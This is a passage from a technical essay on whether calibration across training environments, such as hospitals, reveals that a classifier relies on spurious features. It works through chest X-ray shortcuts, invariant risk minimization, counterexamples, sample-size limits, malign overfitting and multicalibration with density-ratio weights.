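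Medical images meet the last condition. Zech and colleagues' detector identified hospitals almost perfectly, and even networks that weren't trained to recognize hospitals learn features that reveal them. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four public datasets. A linear classifier on the networks' internal features could identify the source of an image almost perfectly, even for hospitals that were not in the training data. The same features gave only 70–80% accuracy on the diseases. A network trained to tell two of the datasets from the other two did so with 99.6% accuracy using only the central 8×8 pixels of each image.

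The same holds for other kinds of images. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested 11 pretrained models on pictures of blood cells. For every model, a linear classifier on its features had at least 99% accuracy at identifying which of four scanners took a picture, but only 78% to 97% at identifying the type of cell. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that the site where a brain scan was taken can be predicted from a model's features and even from a degraded version of the image. The patients' measured attributes did not explain this.

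A network can encode the hospital without using it in its diagnosis, but there are signs that networks do use it. When Zech and colleagues trained a network on Mount Sinai and NIH images together, its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test images but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. They think the network probably adjusted its scores to each hospital's base rate, which helps only when the test set mixes the two hospitals.

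Compton and colleagues looked for a more specific pattern. A model that uses the hospital as a sign of disease should become more accurate on ill patients from the hospital with more disease and on healthy patients from the other, and less accurate on the other two combinations of hospital and diagnosis. In 47 of 108 comparisons between training on one hospital and training on two, adding the second hospital lowered accuracy on the worst of the four combinations, and 37 of those 47 showed the predicted pattern.

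It is harder to say whether networks get close enough to the best predictor. Nobody can measure L* for X-rays, because nobody knows how much of the uncertainty about a diagnosis is unavoidable. The bound is also weak unless the excess loss is tiny. An excess of 0.01 allows an average gap of 0.1, even with the tighter constant, and allows any gap for a hospital that supplies only 1% of the patients. Networks can also be miscalibrated because they overfit the training set.

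The theorem therefore implies that image models should tend towards calibration in every training hospital as they improve, not that today's models are already calibrated there. Since this holds whether or not a model uses the marks, good calibration becomes weaker evidence that a model ignores them as models improve.

Training a network for invariance does not reliably prevent this. In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that a representation containing only the environment satisfies the condition Y ⫫ E | Φ(X). They built a dataset of coloured digits to test whether this matters. The label is whether the digit is below 5, with 25% of labels flipped, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. One training environment has 90% positive labels and the other has 10%.

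Positives are typically green in the first environment and blue in the second, while negatives are typically red in both. A fraction ρ of the images in each class have their class's typical colour. The table gives the accuracy on test data in which most positives are red.

| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRMv1 | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
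| IRMv1 with matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Network that sees only grey images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

In this dataset, colour identifies the environment only approximately. Given the probabilities above, a model that scores each colour by its pooled frequency of positives has an ECE of about 0.09 in both training environments at ρ = 0.9, so an exact calibration test would still reject it. Part of the failure may therefore come from the weakness of IRMv1's penalty rather than from the invariance condition itself.

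Guo and colleagues propose another penalty, "matching", which pushes the network's internal features to have the same distribution in both environments among images with the same label. This rules out a representation that contains only the environment, but not one that combines the watermark and the mark. In that example, 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones get a score of 0.9 in both hospitals, so the distributions already match.

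A better check is to measure calibration in a hospital outside the training data. The proof above does not cover such a hospital, because f* is an average over the training hospitals only. In a hospital with A's watermark and B's habits, the model would be miscalibrated, which would reveal its reliance on the watermark. But a new hospital may also have a different base rate, which can make a model miscalibrated even if it ignores the watermark.

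### Constant patterns inside a changing feature

Part of a spurious feature can stay the same between hospitals while the rest changes. Suppose technicians use no mark, a small mark or a large mark, and half the patients in each hospital are ill.

| Size of mark | Share of ill patients in A | Share of healthy patients in A | Share of ill patients in B | Share of healthy patients in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
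| None | 40% | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Small | 20% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Large | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |

In hospital A, 33% of patients with a small mark are ill, compared with 83% in hospital B. But in both hospitals, 80% of patients with a large mark are ill, as are 40% of all other patients taken together. A model that predicts 0.8 for a large mark and 0.4 otherwise is therefore calibrated in both. In a hospital where ill and healthy patients get large marks equally often, half the patients are ill whether or not they have a large mark, so both of the model's probabilities are wrong.

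This again breaks the assumption of a linear score. If the score rises in proportion to the size of the mark, patients with no mark and patients with a small mark get different scores, and neither score means the same thing in both hospitals.

More hospitals make such patterns rarer but do not eliminate them if marks can be any size. We can sort the patients by mark size into n narrow ranges. A model can put any share of each range into a high-scoring group, splitting the range by some irrelevant detail of the image. The group must contain the same share a of the ill patients in all k hospitals, and the same share b of the healthy ones. These conditions give 2k linear equations in n unknowns, the shares taken from each range.

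Putting half of every range into the group solves the equations with a = b = 0.5. If n is at least 2k and the 2k distributions of mark sizes are linearly independent, shifting the shares slightly can put a above 0.5 and b below it in every hospital. If base rates are equal, a model that uses only the mark and gives each group its true frequency of illness is then calibrated in every hospital. Each added hospital shrinks the largest possible difference between a and b or leaves it unchanged, and the same is true of the most that such a model can gain from the mark.

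Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a more extreme example, a non-linear classifier that uses spurious features only on cases unlike the training data. They conclude that a guarantee for non-linear models would require training environments that roughly cover all possible environments. They argue that with that coverage, ordinary training should do just as well.

### When the base rate changes

Suppose a model uses only the signs of disease in the lungs, which look the same everywhere, and was trained on data where half the patients were ill. A score of 0.9 then means that the signs multiply the odds of illness by 9. In a hospital where only 10% of patients are ill, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the same signs raise them to 1 to 1. Only 50% of the patients with a score of 0.9 are ill there, so the model is miscalibrated even though it uses no spurious feature. The example violates the assumption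 that the base rate is the same in every environment.

Real base rates differ even more than this. In the datasets of Compton and colleagues, 26.0% of CheXpert images are labeled with edema, compared with 1.2% of PadChest images. If the signs of edema were equally common in both datasets among patients with edema, and also among patients without it, an image with a correct score of 0.9 in CheXpert would have a correct score of about 0.24 in PadChest.

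The natural reply is to adjust the scores before testing them. If π is the base rate in training and πₑ the base rate in hospital e, the adjusted odds are

f(x)/(1 − f(x)) × [πₑ/(1 − πₑ)] / [π/(1 − π)].

If the adjusted scores are calibrated, the change in base rate explains the whole gap. But this adjustment is valid only when the features are effects of the disease. In the earlier table of smokers and non-smokers, 84% was the correct score in both hospitals for smokers with the sign of cancer. Adjusting that score from A's base rate of 12% to B's 26% would raise it to 93%, which is too high because a model that uses both features already accounts for the extra smokers.

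Another option is to check whether patients with the same label have the same distribution of scores in every hospital, f(X) ⫫ E | Y. A model that uses only stable signs passes this check whatever the base rate. Liu and colleagues show why one can't simply require both this condition and calibration. For the best predictor b(X, E), the average difference between hospitals in the scores of patients with the same label is at least C × Q. Here Q is the average distance of a hospital's base rate from the overall one, and C is the fraction of the variance of Y that remains once the features and the hospital are known. If base rates differ and the diagnosis is uncertain, the best predictor passes the calibration test but fails the same-label check.

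One can also discard patients until the base rates match, as Compton and colleagues did with their training data. Adding a second hospital's data had made the result worse in 47 comparisons. Balancing improved the result in 45 of these, but only 33 of the balanced models beat the model trained on one hospital. After balancing, the hospital alone no longer predicts disease. But balancing doesn't help with the combination of watermark and mark, where the base rates were already equal.

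### When a cause is missing or the model is too coarse

In the earlier asbestos example, a model that uses only smoking, which is a genuine cause, might predict a 22% risk for every smoker, when the true rates are 14% in one hospital and 30% in the other. This example violates Wald and colleagues' assumption that there are no hidden variables.

A second model could use both smoking and a watermark that identifies the hospital. It would predict a probability of 0.14 for smokers in one hospital and 0.30 in the other, and be calibrated in both. A calibration test would therefore accept this model even though it relies on a watermark, and reject the first model, which relies on a cause. Using a watermark would also remove the false alarm caused by different base rates.

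A doctor who uses the first model's scores still needs to know that they are miscalibrated, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model relies on something like the marks. The best remedy is to record asbestos exposure. Failing that, one can choose environments in which exposure is equally common, such as two scanners in the same hospital, though the patients may differ even then. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and that pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency ones.

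A model can also have all the relevant features and combine them badly. Suppose that, in every hospital, patients whose only risk factor is heavy smoking have a 40% risk, and those whose only risk factor is dusty work have a 10% risk. A model that only counts risk factors gives both groups a score of 25%. If smokers make up 80% of these patients in hospital A and 20% in hospital B, the true rates are 34% and 16%. The model is miscalibrated in both hospitals even though it uses only stable features, because its score is not the conditional expectation of the label given those features.

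This can't happen under Theorem 1, where the stable features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. Under Theorem 2, where causes can become more or less common, miscalibration may only mean that the classifier's weights on those causes are wrong.

An accuracy requirement helps because separating the smokers from the dusty workers makes the scores correct in both hospitals and, if the two groups are equally large, lowers the squared error among these patients from 0.1875 to 0.165. Requiring accuracy within each hospital also excludes constant models and those that only predict the base rate indicated by a watermark. But it does not exclude the model that combines the watermark and the mark, which is 90% accurate in both hospitals. A threshold of 88% would keep that model and reject the 85% accurate model that uses the lungs.

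| Case | Assumption that fails | Verdict from calibration | What the model relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tubes equally informative on all wards | General position | Pass | Only the tube, which is spurious once emergency patients count |
| Watermark reveals the base rate | Equal base rates | Pass | Only the watermark |
| Watermark and mark combined | Linear score | Pass | Only spurious features |
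| Large marks mean the same in A and B | Linear score | Pass | Only the mark |
| Stable signs, base rate of 50% in training and 10% elsewhere | Equal base rates | Fail | Only stable features |
| Smoking without asbestos | No hidden variables | Fail | Only a cause |
| Smoking and watermark, without asbestos | No hidden variables | Pass | A cause and the watermark |
| Counting risk factors | Stable features have a fixed distribution given the label | Fail | Only stable features |

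## What finite data can establish

The theorems so far assume unlimited data, so "calibrated in hospital A" refers to every patient who could come to A. A real check uses only a sample, so a gap between hospitals may be due to chance, and if no gap appears, there may just be too few patients to detect one. If the classifier was trained on the same sample, good calibration there may not be evidence of good calibration on new patients.

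### How many patients a comparison takes

If a fraction q of the patients with a certain score are ill, the observed fraction among n of them has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). With 100 patients, this is 0.036 for q = 0.85 and 0.022 for q = 0.95. The difference between two such hospitals has a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15/n + 0.95 × 0.05/n) = √(0.175/n),

or 0.042 with 100 patients from each. The table in the Background section had exactly these numbers, 85 of 100 ill in A and 95 of 100 in B. If the two hospitals were really the same, a gap that large would occur only about 2% of the time.

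A smaller sample could easily have missed the difference. Suppose the true rates at the two hospitals are 85% and 95%, and someone tests for a difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 30 patients from each hospital, the test detects the difference only about a quarter of the time, and with 100, about two thirds of the time. An 80% chance of detection requires about 140 patients from each hospital, or about 880 if the true rates are 88% and 92%.

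The 140 patients needed from each hospital must all have the same score. In the table, a quarter of patients scored 0.9, so getting 140 with that score takes 560 patients per hospital. Rare diseases require even more. Only 1.2% of the NIH images showed pneumonia, so a calibrated model can give a score of 0.9 to at most 1.3% of them, and getting 140 with that score would take at least 10,500 images. Testing more scores also raises the chance of a false alarm. When the hospitals don't differ at all, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

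### Why the measured error is off in both directions

The ECE combines all the scores into one number, but estimates of it have two opposite biases. The first is downward, because errors within a bin can cancel (see Background). Kumar, Liang and Ma (*Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, 2019) prove that even with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true calibration error and can be much smaller. For any choice of bins and any model whose scores vary continuously, they construct data on which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. In each bin, the model's scores are far too low for half the cases and far too high for the other half.

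On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, the calibration error of a network with recalibrated scores seemed to be about 0.02 when measured with 15 bins. Finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

Sampling noise has the opposite effect. Even if a score p is exactly right, the frequency among the n(b) patients in a bin differs from p by chance, and the squared difference averages p(1 − p)/n(b). Suppose a perfectly calibrated model scores 400 patients, with 40 in each of ten bins and scores of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Its ECE will average about 0.05, the same as the ECE of hospitals A and B in the Background section, where the scores were wrong. With 100 patients the average would be about 0.10, and with 10,000 about 0.01. A model can therefore seem worse calibrated at a small hospital than at a large one just because it scored fewer patients there.

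If one squares the gaps instead of taking their absolute values, the noise is easy to correct for. In each bin, one subtracts

frequency × (1 − frequency)/(n(b) − 1)

from the squared gap. Kumar and colleagues took this correction from meteorology and proved that it reduces the number of cases needed from roughly proportional to the number of bins to roughly proportional to its square root. It does nothing about errors that cancel inside a bin.

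*V-ECE* (2026) proves that the ECE has no unbiased estimator. When every patient has the same score p and the true frequency is q, the ECE is |q − p|. With n patients, the average value of any estimator is a polynomial in q, which can't equal |q − p| for every q because |q − p| has a corner at q = p.

Better statistical methods cannot get around this without further assumptions. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that if a procedure uses n examples to produce a classifier and guarantees a low ECE whatever the distribution of the data, the classifier must usually give nearly everyone one of at most n² distinct scores. This rules out logistic regression, whose scores vary continuously. One solution is to round the scores to a few fixed values and test the rounded classifier. Another is to assume that the error changes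 smoothly with the score, as *T-Cal* (2022) does to construct an optimal test.

A third option is to measure something else. The Cutoff Calibration Error that Rossellini and colleagues propose is the largest value, over all intervals I of scores, of

|E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) in I}]|,

where 1{...} is 1 if the score lies in I and 0 otherwise. It is zero only for a calibrated classifier. In hospital A of the Background table it is 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375, from the patients who scored 0.1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from n cases is within

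(20 + √(2 log(1/δ)))/√n

of the true value for any distribution. The constant 20 is cautious, and it makes the guarantee weak in practice. To be 95% sure of being within 0.05, one would need about 200,000 patients from each hospital. For some other measures, the number of cases has to grow even faster as the desired precision ε shrinks. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) proves that a number of cases proportional to 1/ε² is not enough for two of them.

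### Calibration on the training data

A flexible model can fit every training example correctly, which researchers call interpolation. Suppose it does so with full confidence, giving a score of 1 to every ill patient in the training set and 0 to every healthy one. Its scores then match the outcomes exactly in hospital A, hospital B and any other group of training patients, so it is perfectly calibrated in every training environment, whichever features it uses. This would be true even if the labels had been assigned by coin flip. A training penalty on calibration error, such as CLOvE, would be zero.

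A linear classifier can also bring its training calibration error arbitrarily close to zero in every hospital if its weighted sum of features is positive for every ill training patient and negative for every healthy one. Multiplying all the weights by a large number then pushes the logistic scores towards 1 for the ill patients and 0 for the healthy ones, without changing any diagnosis.

Real networks come close to this. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) found that deep networks are typically calibrated on their training data, and that their calibration worsened on new data by no more than their classification error did. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026), networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, reached almost perfect training accuracy and almost zero training ECE with every method tested. The methods differed in calibration only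 on test images.

A calibration check therefore needs patients from each hospital who were not in the training data, and the sample sizes above apply only to those patients.

### Malign overfitting

Interpolation often does little harm on new patients from the same hospitals, which researchers call benign overfitting. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that it can nevertheless make an invariant classifier impossible to learn. (Wald and Shalit worked on both this paper and the earlier one on calibration.)

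In their model, ill patients (y = +1) and healthy ones (y = −1) are equally common. Each patient has D features, which form the vector

x = y·μ_c + y·θ·μ_s + noise.

The stable direction μ_c is the same in every environment. The spurious direction μ_s is perpendicular to μ_c, and its strength θ varies by environment from −1 to 1. The noise is Gaussian, with the same variance σ² in every feature. The training data consist of N1 patients from an environment with θ = 1 and N2 from an environment with a different value, θ2. There are many more features than patients (N = N1 + N2).

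With unlimited data, calibration would solve this problem. Among ill patients, the score w·x has mean w·μ_c + θ(w·μ_s) and the same variance in both environments. As in the worked example for the linear theorem, no change in variance can offset the change in mean, so a classifier calibrated in both environments must have w·μ_s = 0.

Wald, Yona and colleagues judge a classifier by its robust error, its error rate at the worst θ between −1 and 1. If w·μ_s and w·μ_c are both positive and w·μ_s is at least as large, the two cancel at some θ between −1 and 0. The classifier does no better than a coin flip there, so its robust error is at least 1/2.

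The theorem concerns classifiers that separate the training data with some room to spare. A classifier has a normalized margin of at least κ if

y(w·x)/‖w‖ > κ·√(σ²D)

for every training patient. Here √(σ²D) is roughly the length of x, which makes κ comparable for different D. Suppose both sample sizes are above 65, κ is at most 1/(4√N), and θ2 is not too far below zero. Then there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of features for which each of the following holds with probability at least 99%:

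1. A two-stage algorithm finds a classifier whose robust error is below any chosen target.
2. A simple average of y·x over the training patients separates the data with a margin above 1/(4√N).
3. If the directions μ_c and μ_s are random, any classifier that an algorithm learns from the data and that separates them with margin κ has a robust error of at least 1/2.

The classifier w = μ_c is invariant and separates the data. But many other classifiers separate the data just as well, and no algorithm can reliably pick out the invariant one.

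To see why, scale the noise so that each patient's noise vector has length about 1. With so many features, the noise vectors of different patients are almost perpendicular. Any part of w that is not a combination of the training patients is a guess at a random direction in a huge space, so it has almost no effect on w·μ_c or w·μ_s. That leaves

w = Σ βᵢyᵢxᵢ,

scaled to length 1. Since the patients barely overlap and the signals are weak, patient i's own margin is roughly βᵢ. A margin of κ for everyone therefore forces every βᵢ to be at least about κ.

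Now suppose θ2 = 0, so that only patients from the first environment carry the spurious signal. Let r_c and r_s be the lengths of μ_c and μ_s. Then w·μ_s is roughly r_s² times the sum of βᵢ over the first environment, so it is at least about r_s²N1κ. Similarly, w·μ_c is roughly r_c² times the sum of βᵢ over both environments, and the second environment adds at most about √N2 to that sum because w has length 1. If r_s²/r_c² is large enough compared with 1 + √N2/(N1κ), then w·μ_s exceeds w·μ_c.

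Removing the spurious direction would require the βᵢ of the first environment to sum to about zero, so some of them would be zero or negative. The classifier would then no longer separate those patients with the required margin.

The two-stage algorithm gives up on fitting every patient:

1. Split each environment's data in half. From the first halves, compute one classifier per environment, w₁ and w₂, by averaging y·x.
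2. On the second halves, choose two numbers v₁ and v₂ so that the combined score v₁(w₁·x) + v₂(w₂·x) agrees with the labels as well as possible, subject to ill patients having the same average score in both environments.

The second stage sets only two numbers, so it cannot memorize the data. With enough patients, the constraint forces v₁θ1 + v₂θ2 close to zero, which removes the spurious direction. If θ1 = 1 and θ2 = 0, then v₁ ≈ 0, so the algorithm relies almost entirely on the environment without a spurious signal, even if that environment is smaller.

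A held-out calibration check can still be useful despite the theorem. Suppose a separating classifier has w·μ_s = w·μ_c, and someone rescales its scores to be calibrated at θ = 1. At θ = 0 its signal is half as strong, so the true log-odds are half of what the scores imply. A score of 0.9 implies odds of 9 to 1, but the true odds are 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. About 100 held-out patients with that score from each environment would reveal the gap 80% of the time. The training patients would not reveal it, because the classifier classifies all of them correctly, and a rescaling that pushes their scores to 0 and 1 would look perfectly calibrated.

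### Simulations and waterbirds

The simulations used 800 patients with θ = 1 and 100 with θ = 0, and a spurious signal twice as long as the stable one (r_s = 2, r_c = 1). Wald, Yona and colleagues increased the number of features and compared ERM, the two-stage algorithm and five methods meant to produce invariance, including IRMv1. With few features, the invariance methods had a clearly lower robust error than ERM. With more features, every method except the two-stage one fitted the training data perfectly. The invariance methods lost their advantage over ERM, and IRMv1 became almost identical to it.

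This is expected of IRMv1, because its penalty vanishes on data that the classifier fits with full confidence. Wald, Yona and colleagues prove that, with the logistic loss and separable data, IRMv1 converges to the classifier with the largest margin as the limit on the size of the weights is lifted. The impossibility result covers that classifier.

They also tested the idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of photos of waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds. A pretrained network turned each of the 4,795 training images into 512 numbers, and a random transformation expanded or shrank these to between 50 and 2,500 features. They then trained a linear classifier with and without a penalty on the gap in false negative rates, the difference between backgrounds in the share of waterbirds the classifier misses.

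Below about 1,000 features, the penalty reduced the gap on test images. With about 1,000 or more, the classifier fitted all the training images and the penalty had no effect. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

Both stages of this experiment used the whole training set because the penalty already relied on few images. The result therefore supports restricting the penalty to a two-number problem but does not test the value of held-out data. The experiment also measured a gap in error rates rather than in calibration, although in the Gaussian model closing either gap requires w·μ_s = 0.

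### How different the environments are

More patients do not help if the environments are too similar. Zhou and colleagues work out how the two requirements trade off in a linear Gaussian model, where the label depends on m stable directions out of D and the spurious features in environment e are

z = μₑY + noise.

The section on linear models gave the simplest case of the separation γ. In general, for each value of the stable features, we find the spurious feature whose expected value varies most between environments. γ is the root mean square of these largest variations.

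If μₑ is the same in every environment, γ is zero, and the features and label have the same joint distribution everywhere. Any given set of directions then predicts the label as well in one environment as in another, so even unlimited data cannot identify the stable directions.

Since a large γ can still leave some spurious direction unchanged, as with the two kinds of mark, Zhou and colleagues also require the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix F from that section to be at least a fixed multiple of γ². With k environments and n patients in each, the critical sample size is then

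n* = C · m(D − m)/(kγ²),

where m(D − m) is the number of free parameters in a choice of m directions out of D. If n is below n*/2, no method can guarantee an error below some fixed level. Above 2n*, some method achieves an expected squared error of at most a constant times m(D − m)/(nkγ²). The error here is the distance between the estimated and the true set of stable directions.

Halving γ thus quadruples the number of patients needed. Adding equally varied environments reduces the number per environment but not the total nk. So a few very different hospitals can be more useful than many similar ones, as long as they cover every spurious direction, which takes at least D − m + 1 hospitals. A hospital can't use the formula to calculate how many patients it needs, because C depends on unknown properties of the data. The theorem also assumes part of what one would like to prove, namely that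 predictions become measurably less stable farther from the true directions.

### Possible in principle, but perhaps not in practice

Zhou and colleagues construct the earlier gap between what the data determine and what a fast algorithm can recover. They start with a prediction problem in which the label Y depends on the features Z only through one hidden direction v, which involves few of the features. They then add a single spurious feature, W = μₑY + noise, whose relation to Y changes between environments.

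An exhaustive search can find v from a reasonable number of samples. It scores each direction in a fine grid by how well it predicts the label, with a penalty if the direction's covariance with the label differs between environments. But the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of features. Any fast algorithm that came close to v would also solve the original problem of finding the hidden direction.

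The hardness result assumes that this original problem is hard, meaning that in some prediction problems of this kind the data determine v but no fast algorithm can find it. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, which is enough for the worst-case result of Gu and colleagues. It is motivated by the planted clique problem, in which the task is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Many researchers believe that problem is hard, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that its hardness implies their assumption. They also show that a simple Gaussian version of the hidden-direction problem is easy, because averaging the product of each feature and the label reveals v.

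The construction is also weaker evidence about spurious features than it might seem. W is easy to detect because its covariance with the label visibly changes between environments. Finding v among the many stable but useless directions is hard, and it would be just as hard if W did not exist.

### Experiments on diversity

On small synthetic problems with 20 features, four of them stable, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. In another synthetic test, the share of stable features correctly identified rose from 20% to 100% when γ increased from 0.1 to 0.6, and from 70% to 100% when the sample size increased from 200 to 2,000. The default setting had only four environments, while the general condition on directions would require 17. A method could still succeed because each feature was either stable or spurious, so it could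 check them one at a time.

Zhou and colleagues also used three image datasets: ColoredMNIST, where a digit's colour is correlated with its label; CelebA, where gender is correlated with blond hair; and Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy on the group of images classified least accurately. The GroupDRO method trains on the group with the highest loss.

| Dataset | Method | Low diversity | High diversity |
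|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | ERM | 54% | 76% |
| ColoredMNIST | IRM | 61% | 84% |
| CelebA | ERM | 76% | 89% |
| CelebA | IRM | 82% | 90% |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 85% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68% | 84% |
| Waterbirds | IRM | 74% | 86% |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 79% | 87% |

Every method did better with high diversity, but this is weak evidence for the theory. In the CelebA and Waterbirds experiments, the low-diversity environments shared a strong spurious correlation (a bias of 0.9), and the high-diversity environments did not. Any method should improve when the misleading correlation disappears from its training data. ERM, which never compares environments, gained more than IRM on both datasets and almost as much on ColoredMNIST.

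In the low-diversity version of ColoredMNIST, colour had the same relation to the label in both training environments. IRM still beat ERM by 7 points, and a difference between the environments can't explain that lead. A cleaner experiment would hold the pooled correlation fixed and vary only how much the correlation differs between environments.

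## Multicalibration: asking for calibration in many weighted groups

Checking calibration in each hospital treats every hospital as one group of patients. Multicalibration requires calibration in many groups at once, including groups that overlap. A later version lets some patients count more than others, and with suitable weights it is equivalent to calibration across environments.

### Groups that a model might overlook

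*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration to prevent a form of discrimination. Suppose a bank's model predicts who will repay a mortgage, and most people in some community can't afford one. The model could give everyone there the community's average repayment rate. It would be calibrated on the community, but residents who could easily repay would not get a loan. If a simple rule identifies those residents, and the model must also be calibrated on them, it can't give them the community average.

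Given a collection of groups, f is multicalibrated if, for every group G and every score p that occurs in it,

E[Y | f(X) = p, X in G] = p.

In the approximate version, the two sides may differ by up to α, and a fraction α of each group may be left out. The collection of groups can be huge, for example every group that four yes-or-no attributes can describe. The number of labelled examples that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The algorithm looks for a group and a score where the predictions are off, shifts those predictions, and repeats. Every shift brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, so the process must end.

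Requiring multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. For any set of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has a squared error at most 6α above that of the best one in the set. This is because the true probability E[Y | X] is multicalibrated for every collection of groups, as long as the features determine who belongs to each group. Hospitals may not meet this condition, because an X-ray may not show where it was taken.

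### From groups to weights

A group can be written as a function h that is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. Multicalibration then requires

E[h(X)(Y − f(X)) | f(X) = p] = 0

for every h in the collection and every score p. The formula still makes sense if h takes other values. A patient with h = 3 counts three times, and one with h = 0.5 counts half. Such an h is called a grouping function.

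Weighting the members of one population can make it resemble another. In the earlier lung cancer example, 20% of patients smoke in hospital A and 60% in hospital B, and in both hospitals 40% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have cancer. To make A's patients resemble B's, we give each smoker in A a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each non-smoker a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

| 100 patients from A | Number | With cancer | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted number with cancer |
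|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20 | 8 | 3 | 60 | 24 |
| Non-smokers | 80 | 4 | 0.5 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 12 | | 100 | 26 |

The weighted cancer rate is 26%, the same as the rate in B. The weight w(x) = p_B(x)/p_A(x) is called a density ratio. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.12 is calibrated in A, but not once this weight is applied. A model that gives smokers 0.40 and non-smokers 0.05 is calibrated with or without the weight.

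### New populations with the same risks

The example is a case of covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes but patients with the same features have the same risk everywhere. For any quantity g that depends on the features and the label, weighting then gives

E in A of [w(X) g(X, Y)] = E in B of [g(X, Y)].

So if a model is multicalibrated in A for a family of weights that includes w, it is calibrated in B, even if nobody has collected data there. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to a 2022 paper by Michael Kim and colleagues.

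Kim and colleagues wanted to estimate averages, such as the cancer rate in a population with no recorded diagnoses. The usual method, propensity scoring, must estimate new weights from the features of each population. A single multicalibrated predictor can instead serve many populations, a property that Kim and colleagues call universal adaptability. According to *HappyMap* (2023), its estimates are competitive with those from the best weight in the family. Multiaccuracy, which requires E[h(X)(Y − f(X))] = 0 for each h without conditioning on the score f(X), is enough for this. *Multi-CATE* (2024) applies the same idea to estimating treatment effects.

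The true density ratio will rarely be in the family exactly. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, bound the resulting error. For a yes-or-no label, a simplified version of their bound on the average error in the new population is

α/c + ‖w − h/c‖

for any h in the family and any positive number c, where ‖·‖ is the root mean square over the original population. Here α is the largest weighted error, |E[h(X)(Y − f(X))]|, that the model may have for any h. If the new population consists only of a group that made up 5% of the old one, then h is the group's indicator, c is 0.05 and the second term vanishes. The bound is then 20α, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows an error of 0.2.

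Ye and Li also study MCBoost, an algorithm that repairs an existing model. In each round, a simple model called the "auditor" finds a pattern in the errors, and the algorithm subtracts a multiple of that pattern from the predictions. It stops when the worst remaining pattern, measured on validation data, falls below a threshold. In the limit, the repaired model is calibrated for all sums of the patterns that the auditor can produce. If the patterns are constant corrections on a fixed list of groups, summing them adds little, but sums of small decision trees can approximate many different weights.

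The guarantee at the stopping point assumes that the auditor always finds at least a fixed share of the worst violation. This assumption is hard to verify because a weak auditor may miss the remaining errors. In Ye and Li's simulations, auditors without access to two group labels hardly improved calibration on those groups. On new populations with more complicated weights, auditors based on decision trees clearly reduced bias and squared error, while simpler auditors helped little.

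Wu and colleagues prove a stronger result about individual predictions. If the family of weights is rich enough, a multicalibrated model's squared error is within 3γ of the lowest possible in every population covered. However, the tolerance has to be γ⁶/(256m²), where m is the number of different scores. For ten scores and a guarantee of 0.03, that is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is too small to verify on any real dataset.

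None of this involves spurious features yet, because under covariate shift E[Y | X] is the best prediction in every population, so a classifier has no reason to ignore any feature. The technicians' marks violate the covariate shift assumption, because patients with cloudy lungs and a mark have an 85% chance of being ill in the first hospital and 95% in the second. Weighting the first hospital's patients by their features can make such patients more common, but 85% of them will still be ill.

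### Weights that depend on the diagnosis

Wu and colleagues therefore let the weight also depend on the label, writing it as h(x, y). In the two-hospital example with marks, half the patients in each hospital are ill. Hospital A marks half of its ill patients and half of its healthy ones, while hospital B marks 77% of its ill patients and 23% of its healthy ones. If we pool equal numbers of patients from both, the density ratio of each hospital to the pool depends only on the mark and the diagnosis.

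| Patient | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, marked | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| Healthy, marked | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| Ill, unmarked | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| Healthy, unmarked | 0.79 | 1.21 |

In the pooled data, 91% of patients with cloudy lungs and a mark are ill. The figure is 85% under A's weights and 95% under B's, so a model that predicts 0.91 for these patients fails both tests. The model that uses only the lungs passes both.

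In general, the weight for hospital e is

h_e(x, y) = p_e(x, y)/p(x, y) = P(e | x, y)/P(e),

where p without a subscript refers to the pool. Multicalibration for these weights is the same as calibration in every hospital, which by Lemma 1 of Wald and colleagues means invariance with correct scores.

The new part is an approximate version. Wu and colleagues measure how badly f fails for a weight h by

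K(h) = average over scores p of (E[h(X, Y)(Y − p) | f(X) = p])².

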